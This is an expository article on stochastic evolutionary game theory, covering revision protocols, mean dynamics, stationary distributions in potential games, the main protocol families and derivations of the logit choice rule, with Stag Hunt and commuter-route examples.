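# Exponential revision protocols and the logit choice rule in stochastic evolutionary game theory

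## Population games, revision protocols and long-run behaviour

Stochastic evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members play the same game repeatedly and occasionally change strategy. Each agent follows a revision protocol, a simple rule that sets how often it switches from one strategy to another given current payoffs, rather than working out an equilibrium in advance. Chance affects both when agents switch and which strategy they switch to. The main question is which mixes of strategies the population spends its time in. The answer depends on the population's starting point over moderate time spans, but over very long ones it may depend only on the game, the number of agents and the protocol.

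Under many revision protocols, agents nearly always choose the strategy with the highest current payoff. These protocols differ only in how they distribute the occasional mistakes, but those differences can determine which of several equilibria the population occupies in the long run. The best-known noisy protocol is the logit choice rule, under which an agent picks each strategy with probability proportional to an exponential function of its payoff. William Sandholm, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, placed the logit rule inside a larger class, the exponential protocols. For every protocol in this class, one can write down the population's long-run behaviour exactly if the game is a potential game.

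### Population games

A population game has many small agents. An agent's payoff depends on their own strategy and on how many others play each strategy, but not on who those others are. The strategies are numbered 1 to n, and the population state x = (x_1, …, x_n) lists the share of agents playing each one. The shares are non-negative and sum to one, so the possible states form a simplex, which is a line segment for two strategies and a triangle for three. The game is a function F, where F_i(x) is the payoff to strategy i at state x. A state is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use earns at least as much as every alternative, so that no agent gains by switching alone.

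Random matching is the easiest way to get such a game. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, uses Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each go after hare or stag. A hare hunter earns h whatever the partner does. A stag hunter earns s, which is more than h, if the partner also hunts stag, and nothing otherwise. Let a large population meet in random pairs, and let x now stand for the share hunting stag. The expected payoffs are

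F_H(x) = h and F_S(x) = s·x.

Stag has the higher payoff exactly when the share x of agents hunting stag exceeds h/s. There are three equilibria: everyone hunts hare, everyone hunts stag, or a share h/s hunts stag and both strategies have the same payoff. With h = 2 and s = 3, the threshold is 2/3. All agents would be better off if everyone hunted stag, but hare has the higher current payoff in two thirds of the possible states.

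Congestion games, which go back to work on road traffic by Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten in 1956, are population games that do not come from pairwise matching. Commuters choose among paths from home to work, and each path is a set of road links. The delay on a link grows with the share of drivers who use it, and a driver's payoff is minus the total delay along the path. The smallest case has two separate roads, with delay 2x_1 on the first and 1 + x_2 on the second, where x_1 and x_2 are the shares of drivers on each. The delays are equal, at 4/3, when two thirds of the drivers take the first road, and this is the only equilibrium. Real delays are seldom linear. They barely change until a road fills up and then climb steeply, which is one reason to define population games more generally than random matching requires.

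### From single switches to a Markov chain

Each agent in a finite population of N agents has an alarm clock. The times between rings are independent and exponentially distributed with rate R, so the rings form a Poisson process. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the chance of a ring in the next instant does not depend on how long ago the clock last rang. When the clock of an agent playing i rings, the agent looks at the current payoffs π = F(x) and switches to j with probability ρ_ij(π, x)/R, or otherwise keeps playing i. R can be any number large enough that these switching probabilities sum to at most one. A larger R produces more rings but proportionally fewer switches per ring, so an agent playing i switches to j at rate ρ_ij regardless of R.

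Revision protocols rest on two assumptions: agents reconsider their strategies only occasionally (inertia), and when they do, they respond to current conditions without forecasting (myopia). Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, defends the two together, arguing that myopia makes most sense when everyone else adjusts slowly, because a strategy that does well today will then probably do well for a while. This defence is weaker where agents can see a change coming, and Matsui and Matsuyama (1995) built a rival model in which agents still revise only occasionally but look ahead.

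Since the agents are interchangeable, the state x is all one needs to track. It lives on a grid of points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/N. The next ring comes from an i player with probability x_i, and that player switches to j with probability ρ_ij/R. Writing e_i for the state at which everyone plays i, the process therefore jumps from x to x + (e_j − e_i)/N with probability

x_i ρ_ij(F(x), x)/R,

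and with the remaining probability it stays at x. This is a Markov chain: the current state contains everything that bears on the future.

### The mean dynamic

Over a short time dt, the N·x_i agents playing i send about N·x_i·ρ_ij·dt of their number to strategy j. Add up the arrivals at strategy i, subtract the departures and divide by N. The result is the mean dynamic,

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j ρ_ji − x_i Σ_j ρ_ij,

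that is, inflow minus outflow. Sandholm (2009), in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, has an example with no incentives in it whatever. There are two strategies, Left and Right. Clocks ring at rate 1, and an agent whose clock rings flips a fair coin and switches on heads. If x is the share on Right, the inflow is (1 − x)/2 and the outflow x/2, so dx/dt = 1/2 − x. The population heads for an even split, and its distance from that split shrinks like e^(−t).

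The random process follows this deterministic path closely when N is large. The result rests on a theorem that Kurtz proved in 1970. Suppose the mean dynamic is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its velocity changes at a bounded rate from one state to the next, and suppose the starting states of the processes converge to x_0 as N grows. Let x_t be the solution of the mean dynamic from x_0 and X_t^N the random state at time t. Then for every finite horizon T and every ε > 0,

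lim_{N→∞} P( sup_{0≤t≤T} |X_t^N − x_t| < ε ) = 1.

This follows from the law of large numbers. In a brief interval, the number of rings is proportional to N, and each ring moves the state by at most order 1/N. The state hardly changes while many nearly identical, independent decisions accumulate, so their average determines how it moves. Benaïm and Weibull (2003) sharpened the theorem by showing that the probability of a deviation falls exponentially in N. Roth and Sandholm (2013) extended it to cases such as exact best response, where the direction of motion jumps.

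One fixes T first and then finds a large enough N, and no single N works for all T. If every switch has positive probability at every state, as under the logit rule, the process can travel from any grid point to any other (it is irreducible). Because the grid is finite, the process then visits every point infinitely often with probability one, so it eventually leaves any narrow band around the deterministic path. In the coin-flipping population, the mean dynamic settles at one half, but the actual process will at some date have everyone on Right.

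### Stationary distributions and detailed balance

For the very long run one needs a different object. Write P_xy for the probability that a ring takes the process from x to y. A stationary distribution μ is a set of weights on the grid, summing to one, with

Σ_x μ(x) P_xy = μ(y) for every y.

An irreducible process has exactly one stationary distribution, μ. The probability that the process is in state x at time t tends to μ(x) as t grows, and along almost every run the fraction of time spent at x also tends to μ(x). Neither limit depends on the initial state, so unique predictions are possible even when the mean dynamic has several stable rest points.

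Finding μ is usually hard work, since there is one equation per state. A hundred agents with three strategies already give 5,151 states. The exception is a process that satisfies detailed balance,

μ(x) P_xy = μ(y) P_yx for all x and y.

In the long run, such a process moves from x to y as often as from y to x. It is called reversible because it is statistically the same when run backwards. Summing the reversibility condition over x gives the stationarity equation, so any distribution that satisfies the condition is the stationary one. Most processes are not reversible. For example, a population that tends to cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock makes each of those moves more often than its reverse.

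With two strategies detailed balance comes free. The states lie on a line, each switch moves the process one step along it, and between two upward crossings of the same gap there has to be a downward one. Call the strategies 0 and 1, let x be the share playing 1, and abbreviate ρ_01(F(x), x) to ρ_01(x). At each ring the process moves up with probability p(x) = (1 − x)ρ_01(x)/R and down with probability q(x) = xρ_10(x)/R. Balance across the gap below j/N requires

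μ(j/N) q(j/N) = μ((j−1)/N) p((j−1)/N),

so each weight equals the one before it times a ratio. Multiplying the ratios from the bottom of the grid up to x gives the birth-and-death formula:

μ(x)/μ(0) = ∏_{j=1}^{Nx} [(N − j + 1)/j] · [ρ_01((j−1)/N) / ρ_10(j/N)].

The clock rate R cancels, and μ(0) is set so that the weights sum to one. The product of the first bracket's terms is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose which Nx agents play strategy 1. Incentives affect μ only through the second bracket. For the coin-flippers that bracket always equals one, so μ is a binomial distribution. With 100 agents, the share playing Right averages one half with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the state where everyone plays Right has weight 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31).

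So an event that recurs infinitely often may still not occur on any human timescale. Sandholm concludes that analysis should usually start from the mean dynamic and that stationary distributions suit only interactions of "exceptional durability".

The formula also helps explain why protocols that behave similarly in the short run can differ in the long run. Sandholm, in *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability*, points out that the mean dynamic depends on the difference between upward and downward probabilities, whereas the stationary distribution depends on their ratio. Suppose that along some stretch of the grid one protocol moves the state up with probability 0.02 and down with probability 0.01, while another has probabilities 0.50 and 0.49. The expected drift is the same, but over fifty grid steps the stationary weight grows by a factor of 2^50, roughly 10^15, under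 the first protocol and by a factor of less than 3 under the second.

### Stochastic stability

Let η be the noise level, which governs how often agents choose suboptimal strategies. For fixed N and η, the stationary distribution μ puts some weight on every state, even if nearly all of it lies close to one equilibrium. Theorists therefore take limits to get a clean prediction. A state is stochastically stable if it keeps weight in the stationary distribution as η goes to zero, as N goes to infinity, or as both happen. Sandholm also uses a stricter notion for two-strategy games, in which a state is uniquely stochastically stable if all of the weight ends up in every neighbourhood of it, whichever limit is taken first.

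A claim that a state is stable therefore needs to specify the limit. In the small noise double limit, η goes to zero before N grows, so the result depends on the rarity of mistakes. In the large population double limit, N grows first, and the result depends on the large number of independent decisions. The two limits lead to the same states under many protocols, but to different states under some imitative ones.

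### Potential games and clever payoffs

With three or more strategies the state can move around loops, and detailed balance generally fails. Potential games are the main case in which it can survive. For a continuous population, F is a potential game if there is a single function f with

∂f/∂x_i = F_i for every strategy i.

When a few agents move from i to j, f changes at the rate F_j − F_i, so profitable switches always raise the potential. For smooth payoffs, such an f exists exactly when ∂F_i/∂x_j = ∂F_j/∂x_i, which means that an extra j player affects the payoff of i players as much as an extra i player affects that of j players. Congestion games satisfy this condition because drivers on different paths delay each other only on the links those paths share. In the two-road example, the potential is f(x) = −(x_1² + x_2 + x_2²/2), which is largest at the equilibrium, where two thirds of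 the drivers take the first road.

A weaker definition is enough for questions about switching, since it requires f to match payoff differences only. By that standard every two-strategy game has a potential, which one finds by integrating the payoff difference. For Stag Hunt this gives

f(x) = (s/2)x² − hx.

With h = 2 and s = 3, the potential is 0 when everyone hunts hare, falls to −2/3 at the mixed equilibrium and rises to −1/2 when everyone hunts stag. Both conventions are local maxima, and the potential is higher at the hare convention.

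In a finite population there is a complication: an agent who switches also shifts the state by 1/N, and with it the payoffs. Sandholm builds this into the definition. A game with N agents is a potential game if some function f^N satisfies, for every possible switch from i to j,

F_j(x + (e_j − e_i)/N) − F_i(x) = f^N(x + (e_j − e_i)/N) − f^N(x).

The first term on the left is the payoff the agent would receive after switching. Agents use clever payoffs if they base their choice on this term, and simple payoffs if they use F_j(x) instead, which ignores the effect of their own switch on the population state.

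Suppose seven of eleven hunters hunt stag, with h = 2 and s = 3, and no hunter is matched with themselves. Each stag hunter has six fellow stag hunters among ten possible partners and earns 1.8 on average. A hare hunter who uses simple evaluation compares 1.8 with 2 and stays with hare. A clever hare hunter switches, because seven of their ten possible partners hunt stag and switching would therefore earn them 2.1. If k agents hunt stag, the potential of this game is 0.15k(k − 1) − 2k. It rises from −7.7 at k = 7 to −7.6 at k = 8, which equals the clever agent's gain of 0.1. Under simple evaluation, the move from seven to eight looks like a loss of 0.2 and the move back looks like a loss of 0.1. No single function can match both changes, since it would have to fall in both directions.

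The two kinds of evaluation can rank strategies differently. Sandholm gives a two-strategy game, with payoffs that depend on N, in which simple agents always prefer a strictly dominated strategy. Someone playing the dominated strategy faces one more opponent who plays the other strategy than someone playing the dominant one does, and in that game the extra opponent raises the payoff by more than the dominated strategy lowers it. For any fixed matching game the discrepancy fades as N grows, and Sandholm regards the choice between the two evaluations as largely one of convenience in large populations. The choice matters for exact results at a given N, since the proof that logit choice satisfies detailed balance in potential games requires clever agents.

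### How the approach arose

Foster and Young (1990), Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) introduced the idea of selecting among equilibria by adding small, persistent randomness and studying behaviour over the very long run. The two 1993 papers are the usual source for mutations, which are errors whose probability does not depend on the payoff lost. Blume (1993) introduced logit choice to this literature, making mistakes less likely the more payoff they lose. Potential functions developed separately, from the traffic model of 1956 through Rosenthal's finite congestion games of 1973 to Monderer and Shapley's general definition in 1996.

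Part of Sandholm's contribution was to combine these pieces in one framework, with the game, the protocol and the population size as separate inputs. In 2001 he extended potential games to continuous populations, and in 2003 he used Kurtz's theorem to justify the mean dynamic for general protocols. The January 2009 draft of his book contains the exact stationary distribution of a finite potential game only for logit choice. By March 2010 he had extended this result to all exponential protocols, including those in which agents find new strategies by watching one another.

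## How revision protocols are classified

Theorists classify revision protocols by how agents find alternative strategies, what agents must know, and how switching rates respond to payoffs. Protocols that are grouped together under one criterion may be separated under another.

### Where candidate strategies come from

A commuter who wants a new route can look at a map or ask a colleague. Under a direct protocol agents use the map: they pick candidates from a list of all strategies, whether or not anyone plays them. Under an imitative protocol they pick another agent at random and consider that agent's strategy. The chance of meeting a j player is x_j, so the switching rate has the form

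ρ_ij = x_j r_ij,

where r_ij carries the response to payoffs. Agents do not need to know x_j. It enters only because common strategies are easier to come across.

Under an imitative protocol, if nobody plays j, then x_j = 0 and nobody will ever adopt it, however attractive it is. Suppose every driver in the two-road example takes the second road and has a delay of 2. The first road has no delay, but there is nobody on it to copy. Under a direct protocol, agents are assumed to know all the options, so they can switch to one that nobody is using.

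In a finite population, direct and imitative protocols also give agents slightly different payoff information. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2018) point out in *An Introduction to ABED*, a paper on their simulation software, that an agent who tests a strategy against everyone else learns what they would earn after switching, whereas an agent who watches someone else learns only what that person earns now. Clever payoffs are therefore the natural assumption for direct protocols, and simple payoffs for imitative ones.

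### What agents have to know

The protocols that require the least information use only one payoff. An agent might abandon a strategy that has a low payoff and copy the next person they meet, using only their own payoff, or decide whether to copy someone based only on that person's payoff. Comparing the two requires both payoffs, and finding a best response requires the payoffs of all strategies. The population's average payoff is even harder to obtain because it also depends on how many agents play each strategy, and Sandholm considers this requirement too demanding for typical applications.

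In all these cases the game affects behaviour only through current payoffs. Sandholm calls such protocols reactive. Under a prospective protocol, agents know enough about the payoff functions to work out what they would earn at other states. Almost all of the literature, including the work on exponential protocols, concerns reactive protocols.

### How the rates behave

A protocol is continuous if small changes in payoffs and in the state cause only small changes in the switching rates. Exact best response is discontinuous. In the Stag Hunt with h = 2 and s = 3, a revising agent always hunts hare when 66 percent of the population hunts stag, and always hunts stag when 67 percent does. Few real agents have information that precise. The discontinuity also allows the mean dynamic to have many solutions from one starting point. From the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game, the population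 may stay there, or it may leave for either convention, immediately or after any length of time.

A protocol has full support if every switch has positive probability at every state. Logit choice has full support, but best response does not, nor does any protocol under which agents switch only to something better. Without full support, long-run behaviour may depend on the starting point. In a stag hunt, for example, best responders who all start by hunting hare will never switch to stag, and the reverse is also true. An imitative protocol cannot have full support, however noisy r_ij is, because agents in a unanimous population have no other strategy to copy. Modellers get around this by adding mutations or committed agents, who never change strategy.

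The remaining criterion is whether the choice depends on the agent's current strategy. Sandholm uses the name target protocol for a rule under which ρ_ij is the same for every i. Write τ_j for the common rate of switching to j, λ for the sum of these rates, and σ_j = τ_j/λ. The mean dynamic is then

dx_i/dt = τ_i − λx_i = λ(σ_i − x_i),

so the population always moves straight towards the target state σ, although the target itself shifts as payoffs change. Best response and logit are target protocols whose rates sum to one, which makes them choice probabilities. Not every rule based on optimization is a target protocol, however. In a model by Zusai from 2011, revising agents always switch to a best response but revise less often the better their current strategy pays, so their rates do depend on i.

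### Whether the population follows payoffs

Two further conditions concern the mean dynamic rather than the protocol. Write V_i(x) for dx_i/dt at state x. Positive correlation requires

Σ_i V_i(x) F_i(x) > 0 whenever the population is not at rest.

Because the V_i sum to zero, the left side is n times the covariance between the strategies' growth rates and their payoffs. This requirement is weak, since the second-best strategy may grow faster than the best one. But in a potential game, the left side is the rate at which the potential increases, so the potential keeps increasing until the population comes to rest.

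Nash stationarity requires the rest points of the mean dynamic to be exactly the Nash equilibria. Positive correlation implies that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, because no feasible movement from an equilibrium makes the sum of each strategy's payoff times the rate of change of its population share positive. For every rest point to be a Nash equilibrium, enough agents must switch to move the population whenever some could gain by switching.

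Substituting the general mean dynamic into the sum gives

Σ_i V_i F_i = Σ_i Σ_j x_i ρ_ij (F_j − F_i),

which is the flow of switches, with each switch weighted by the payoff difference between the new strategy and the old. Positive correlation therefore holds whenever agents switch only to strategies that currently pay more and at least some switches are taking place.

### The five standard families

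The table lists the best-known protocol from each family. In it, [a]_+ is a if a is positive and zero otherwise, π̄ and F̄ are the average payoff in the population, and b_i is 1 if strategy i is the unique best response and 0 if it is not a best response.

| Protocol and its mean dynamic | Switching rate ρ_ij | dx_i/dt | Payoffs needed | Continuous | Full support | Depends on current strategy | Rest points are the Nash equilibria | Positive correlation |
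|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation (replicator) | x_j[π_j − π_i]_+ | x_i(F_i − F̄) | own, candidate's | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Best response | b_j | b_i − x_i | all | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Logit, a perturbed best response | exp(π_j/η) / Σ_k exp(π_k/η) | exp(F_i/η) / Σ_k exp(F_k/η) − x_i | all | yes | yes | no | approximately | approximately |
| Excess payoff (Brown–von Neumann–Nash) | [π_j − π̄]_+ | [F_i − F̄]_+ − x_i Σ_j [F_j − F̄]_+ | candidate's, average | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
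| Pairwise comparison (Smith) | [π_j − π_i]_+ | Σ_j x_j[F_i − F_j]_+ − x_i Σ_j [F_j − F_i]_+ | own, candidate's | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The replicator dynamic began as a model of natural selection, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978. A strategy's percentage growth rate equals its payoff minus the population average. The protocol behind the dynamic needs little information, but the dynamic's rest points include every state that would be an equilibrium if the unused strategies did not exist, such as the one with all drivers on the second road. Bomze and Nachbar showed that the ones that are not equilibria of the full game are never locally stable, and that no path that starts with every strategy in use converges to them. The population moves slowly near these points, however, so it may take a long time to get away from one.

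Best response has the right rest points and gives up continuity. Logit choice restores continuity and adds full support, but agents then sometimes move against their incentives. Take the Stag Hunt with noise level η = 0.25 and 70 percent of agents hunting stag. Stag pays 2.1 and hare pays 2, so a revising agent chooses stag with probability

e^0.4/(1 + e^0.4) ≈ 0.60.

That is less than the 0.70 who already hunt stag, so the share of stag hunters falls even though stag pays more. The rest points also move, from 0, 2/3 and 1 to about 0.0003, 0.765 and 0.976. Hofbauer and Sandholm found that positive correlation still holds if one replaces payoffs with virtual payoffs, which for logit are F_i − η log x_i up to a constant. The second term adds more to the payoffs of rarer strategies. In the example, hare's virtual payoff is 2.30 and stag's is 2.19, so the population moves toward hare.

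Brown and von Neumann introduced the excess payoff dynamic in 1950, and in 1951 Nash used a discrete version of it to prove that equilibria exist. Under its protocol, an agent may switch to a worse strategy, because someone earning far above the average can still move to a strategy that pays only slightly above it. Positive correlation still holds, because the sum of each strategy's payoff times the rate of change of its population share equals Σ_j [F_j − F̄]_+², which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. The protocol's weakness is that agents must know the average payoff.

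Smith proposed the pairwise comparison dynamic in 1984 for drivers in a road network. An agent needs to know only two payoffs, the dynamic is continuous, and its rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria. Nobody leaves a strategy with the highest payoff for a worse one, so if anyone were playing a worse strategy, the number of agents playing the best ones would grow and the population would not be at rest. Of the five protocols, this one gives the best reason to expect people with limited information to settle at a Nash equilibrium. For the very long run it has the same defect as best response, since without added noise the population can never leave a strict equilibrium.

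Smith's protocol differs from pairwise proportional imitation only in lacking the factor x_j. Izquierdo and colleagues tested the factor's effect by simulating Rock-Paper-Scissors with 1,000 agents, 800 of whom began with Rock. Under imitation the population went through large cycles, much as the replicator dynamic predicts. When the researchers switched mid-run from choosing candidate strategies by imitation to choosing them from a list, the cycles quickly became much smaller but never quite stopped. A little direct search also removes the spurious rest points, which arise only when agents do nothing but imitate. Sandholm showed that hybrid protocols, which combine imitation with some consideration of unused strategies, satisfy both Nash stationarity and positive correlation.

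### Decision rules in agent-based models

The textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* keeps the division between imitative and direct rules but also considers how agents learn a strategy's payoff, which the standard families leave out. Its chapter *Mean Dynamics* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) gives each decision rule a two-part name, such as "imitative pairwise-difference" or "direct best", and combines it with one of two sources of payoffs. Agents either know a strategy's expected payoff or play a single round against a random opponent. A separate noise setting gives the probability that a revising agent ignores the rule and picks a strategy at random. In this scheme, full support therefore comes from uniform mutation unless the rule already provides it, as logit does.

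The source of payoffs can decide the outcome. The textbook's running example is a coordination game in which two A players earn 1 each, two B players earn 2 each, and mismatched players earn nothing. Let x be the share playing B. B has the higher expected payoff when x exceeds 1/3, so best responders who start from x = 0.3 all end up playing A. Now let each revising agent try both strategies once, against separate opponents, and keep whichever did better. The test of B succeeds with probability x, and a success pays 2, which beats anything A can earn. If both tests fail, which happens with probability x(1 − x), the agent tosses a coin. The agent therefore chooses B with probability x + x(1 − x)/2, and the mean dynamic is

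dx/dt = x(1 − x)/2.

This is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so the population goes to B from the same starting point. Both versions count as "direct best", and in both, agents favour strategies that do well.

In the earlier software paper, Izquierdo and colleagues split a revision into three stages: selecting candidates, determining their payoffs and choosing among them. The main options at each stage combine into 25 types of protocol, and they knew of studies of only 16. Logit is one of the choice methods, and it can follow either direct or imitative selection of candidates.

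### Three imitation rules with one mean dynamic

Different protocols can have the same mean dynamic. For an imitative protocol, substituting ρ_ij = x_j r_ij into inflow minus outflow gives

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j (r_ji − r_ij).

Only the net rate r_ji − r_ij matters. Three quite different ways of imitating lead to the same net rate.

Under pairwise proportional imitation, an agent copies only someone who earns more, at a rate proportional to the difference, so r_ij = [π_j − π_i]_+. For any pair of strategies one of the two rates is zero, and

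r_ji − r_ij = [F_i − F_j]_+ − [F_j − F_i]_+ = F_i − F_j.

Under imitation of success, agents look only at the other person's payoff and copy at rate r_ij = π_j − L, where L is a constant below every payoff in the game. The constant cancels:

r_ji − r_ij = (F_i − L) − (F_j − L) = F_i − F_j.

Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, agents look only at their own payoff. They compare it with an aspiration level K, which is above every payoff, and copy whomever they meet at rate r_ij = K − π_i. Again

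r_ji − r_ij = (K − F_j) − (K − F_i) = F_i − F_j.

Carvalho, in *Evolution & Learning in Games*, calls this last rule reinforcement learning and remarks that agents who use it need not even know they are in a game. In all three cases

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j (F_i − F_j) = x_i(F_i − F̄),

which is the replicator dynamic.

In *Agent-based models vs ODE models*, another chapter of the textbook, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm list six agent-based models whose mean dynamic is the replicator dynamic, up to a change of speed. The six models combine each of the three rules with either expected or single-round payoffs. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) contains an elementary proof for agents who compare single-round payoffs and copy only those who did better. The source of payoffs doesn't affect the mean dynamic in these models because the net rates are linear in payoffs, so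 averaging over opponents before or after the comparison gives the same result. If agents instead copy anyone who earns more, however small the difference, the net rates are no longer linear. The mean dynamic is then not the replicator dynamic, and it changes with the source of payoffs.

### Differences and ratios

Over moderate time spans, a large population behaves in much the same way under all three imitation rules. Its long-run behaviour differs between the rules because the ratios of their rates differ. In the earlier Stag Hunt with h = 2 and s = 3, if five sixths of the population hunt stag, the payoff is 2.5 for stag and 2 for hare. For this example, L = −1 and K = 4.

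| Rule | r from hare to stag | r from stag to hare | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | infinite |
| Imitation of success | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 |

Suppose the population is so large that these rates barely change over the next twenty grid steps, and that a committed agent of each type keeps both strategies available. By the birth-and-death formula, the stationary weight grows over those steps by a factor of about 22 under imitation of success and about 315 under imitation driven by dissatisfaction. Under pairwise proportional imitation, no agent switches from stag to hare in this region, so switches back to hare can come only from mutations that the modeller adds separately.

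The constants L and K vanish from the mean dynamic, but they affect these ratios. With L = −10 instead of −1, the two rates under imitation of success become 12.5 and 12. The replicator dynamic is unchanged, but the ratio falls to 1.04, and twenty steps multiply the weight by little more than two. Two imitation rules with the same mean dynamic can select different equilibria in the long run. A classification by mean dynamics groups all these cases together, so it is too coarse for studying stationary distributions. Sandholm's exponential class instead fixes the ratio r_ij/r_ji as a function of the payoff difference.

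## The logit choice rule and where it comes from

Under the logit rule, the odds between two strategies are an exponential function of the difference between their payoffs. An agent who revises at payoffs π = (π_1, …, π_n) picks strategy j with probability

L_j(π) = exp(π_j/η) / Σ_k exp(π_k/η),

whatever strategy the agent is playing at the time. As the noise level η falls to zero, the agent almost always picks a best response. As η grows, the choice approaches a uniform lottery over the n strategies.

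Suppose a commuter has three routes to work, which currently take 20, 21 and 23 minutes. The payoffs are −20, −21 and −23, and η is also in minutes.

| Route | Probability at η = 5 | Probability at η = 1 | Probability at η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.422 | 0.705 | 0.982 |
| 21 minutes | 0.346 | 0.260 | 0.018 |
| 23 minutes | 0.232 | 0.035 | 0.000006 |

Reducing η makes both mistakes rarer, especially the larger one. Going from η = 1 to η = 0.25 divides the chance of taking the 21-minute route by 14 and that of taking the 23-minute route by about 5,800. Under best response with mutations, the two slower routes would be equally likely at every noise level. Sandholm and Staudigl (2016), in *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, describe such differences using a strategy's unlikelihood, the limit of −η log L_j as η goes to zero. For logit,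 this limit is the gap between the best payoff and the payoff to strategy j. At η = 0.25, −η log L_j is already 1.00 for the 21-minute route and 3.00 for the 23-minute route.

### Differences, units and odds

The logit choice probabilities depend only on payoff differences. If roadworks add ten minutes to every route, every exponential in the formula is multiplied by exp(−10/η), and this factor cancels.

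Multiplying all payoffs by a constant c has the same effect as dividing η by c. If the routes took 40, 42 and 46 minutes, a commuter with η = 1 would take the fastest route 88 percent of the time instead of 71 percent, the same as a commuter with η = 0.5 choosing among the original three routes.

Dividing one choice probability by another removes the sum in the denominator:

L_i/L_j = exp((π_i − π_j)/η).

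At η = 1, the 20-minute route is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the 21-minute route, even if the third route closes or becomes the fastest. Adding a new route reduces the probabilities of all existing routes by the same proportion. An agent switches to j at rate L_j regardless of its current strategy, so r_ij/r_ji = L_j/L_i = exp((π_j − π_i)/η), which makes logit an exponential protocol.

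### Random shocks to payoffs

In a random utility model, the agent evaluates each strategy j at π_j + ε_j, where ε_j is a random shock, and picks the strategy with the highest total. The choice probabilities are logit if the shocks are independent and each has the extreme value distribution

P(ε_j ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−z/η − γ)).

Here γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, which gives the shocks a mean of zero. A short proof turns the comparison of payoffs into a race between clocks. Let

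T_j = exp(−(π_j + ε_j)/η − γ),

so that the strategy with the highest total payoff has the smallest T_j. For any t > 0,

P(T_j > t) = P(ε_j < −π_j − η log t − ηγ) = exp(−t·exp(π_j/η)).

T_j is therefore an exponential waiting time with rate λ_j = exp(π_j/η), like the time until an alarm clock rings. The probability that clock i rings first is

∫_0^∞ λ_i e^(−λ_i t) ∏_{j≠i} e^(−λ_j t) dt = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j = L_i(π).

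In this derivation, η also sets the size of the shocks, each of which has a standard deviation of about 1.28η. A commuter with η = 1 typically misjudges each route by a little over a minute, or has passing reasons worth about that much for preferring one route to another.

The weak point of this derivation is the assumption that the shocks follow an extreme value distribution. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, credit McFadden and Yellott with proving that independent shocks lead to logit only if they have this distribution, and see no clear economic or psychological reason why shocks should have it. The distribution is named for approximating the largest of many random draws, but a driver's error in judging the traffic on one road is not the largest of many draws. Normal shocks would be at least as natural, and they lead to probit choice, under which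 the probabilities of mistakes vanish at different rates than under logit as the noise shrinks.

### A cost of control

The agent in the second derivation knows the payoffs exactly but finds it costly to act on them with precision. Such an agent chooses the probabilities y = (y_1, …, y_n) directly, so as to maximize

Σ_j y_j π_j − η Σ_j y_j log y_j.

The first sum is the expected payoff. The second is minus the entropy of y, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It equals zero if the agent plays one strategy for certain and falls to −log n if all n strategies are equally likely, so precision costs up to η log n more than picking at random. The cost becomes infinitely steep as any y_j approaches zero, which keeps every probability positive. With a multiplier κ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, the first-order conditions are

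π_j − η(log y_j + 1) = κ for every j.

At the optimum, the virtual payoffs π_j − η log y_j are the same for all strategies. Hence y_j is proportional to exp(π_j/η), and dividing by the sum of these exponentials gives the logit formula. The objective is strictly concave, so no other choice of y does as well.

With η = 1, a commuter who follows the logit rule travels 0.36 minutes longer on average than one who always takes the fastest route. The entropy of the logit probabilities is 0.71, so the commuter saves control costs equivalent to 0.71 minutes, for a net gain of 0.35 minutes.

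Sandholm and Staudigl (2018), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, generalize the rule by replacing the entropy term with any strictly convex penalty that becomes infinitely steep near the boundary of the simplex. They call the resulting rules perturbed best response protocols. Logit is the case with an entropy penalty, so deriving it from costly control requires assuming that penalty specifically.

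### Rewriting shocks as control costs

Logit can be derived from both random utility and control costs, and this is an instance of a more general result. In *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) proved that a random utility model has the same choice probabilities as some control-cost model if the shocks have a joint density that is positive everywhere, the shocks do not depend on the base payoffs π, and the choice probabilities C_i(π) vary smoothly with π. The shocks may be correlated and may have different distributions for different strategies.

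The argument uses W(π), the expected value of the highest total payoff. A slight rise in π_i raises this maximum one for one in the draws where i wins, and has no effect in the others, so

∂W/∂π_i = C_i(π).

It follows that ∂C_i/∂π_j = ∂C_j/∂π_i, since both are the same second derivative of W. Intuitively, when π_j rises, strategy j takes from i the draws in which the two were nearly tied for first place, and a rise in π_i would move those same draws the other way. W is also convex, and its Legendre transform

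V(y) = max_π [Σ_j y_j π_j − W(π)]

is the required cost function. By the duality between a convex function and its transform, an agent who maximizes Σ_j y_j π_j − V(y) chooses exactly y = C(π). For extreme value shocks, W(π) = η log Σ_j exp(π_j/η), and V is the entropy cost.

The value W(π) equals the expected base payoff plus the average shock to the chosen strategy, so −V(y) is that average shock. For the commuter it is 0.71 minutes, the same as the saving in control costs. The two models predict the same choices, but the reasons for those choices may differ. If the shocks are real changes in taste, the commuter benefits from those 0.71 minutes. If they are errors of judgement, the commuter gains nothing from them and loses 0.36 minutes a day.

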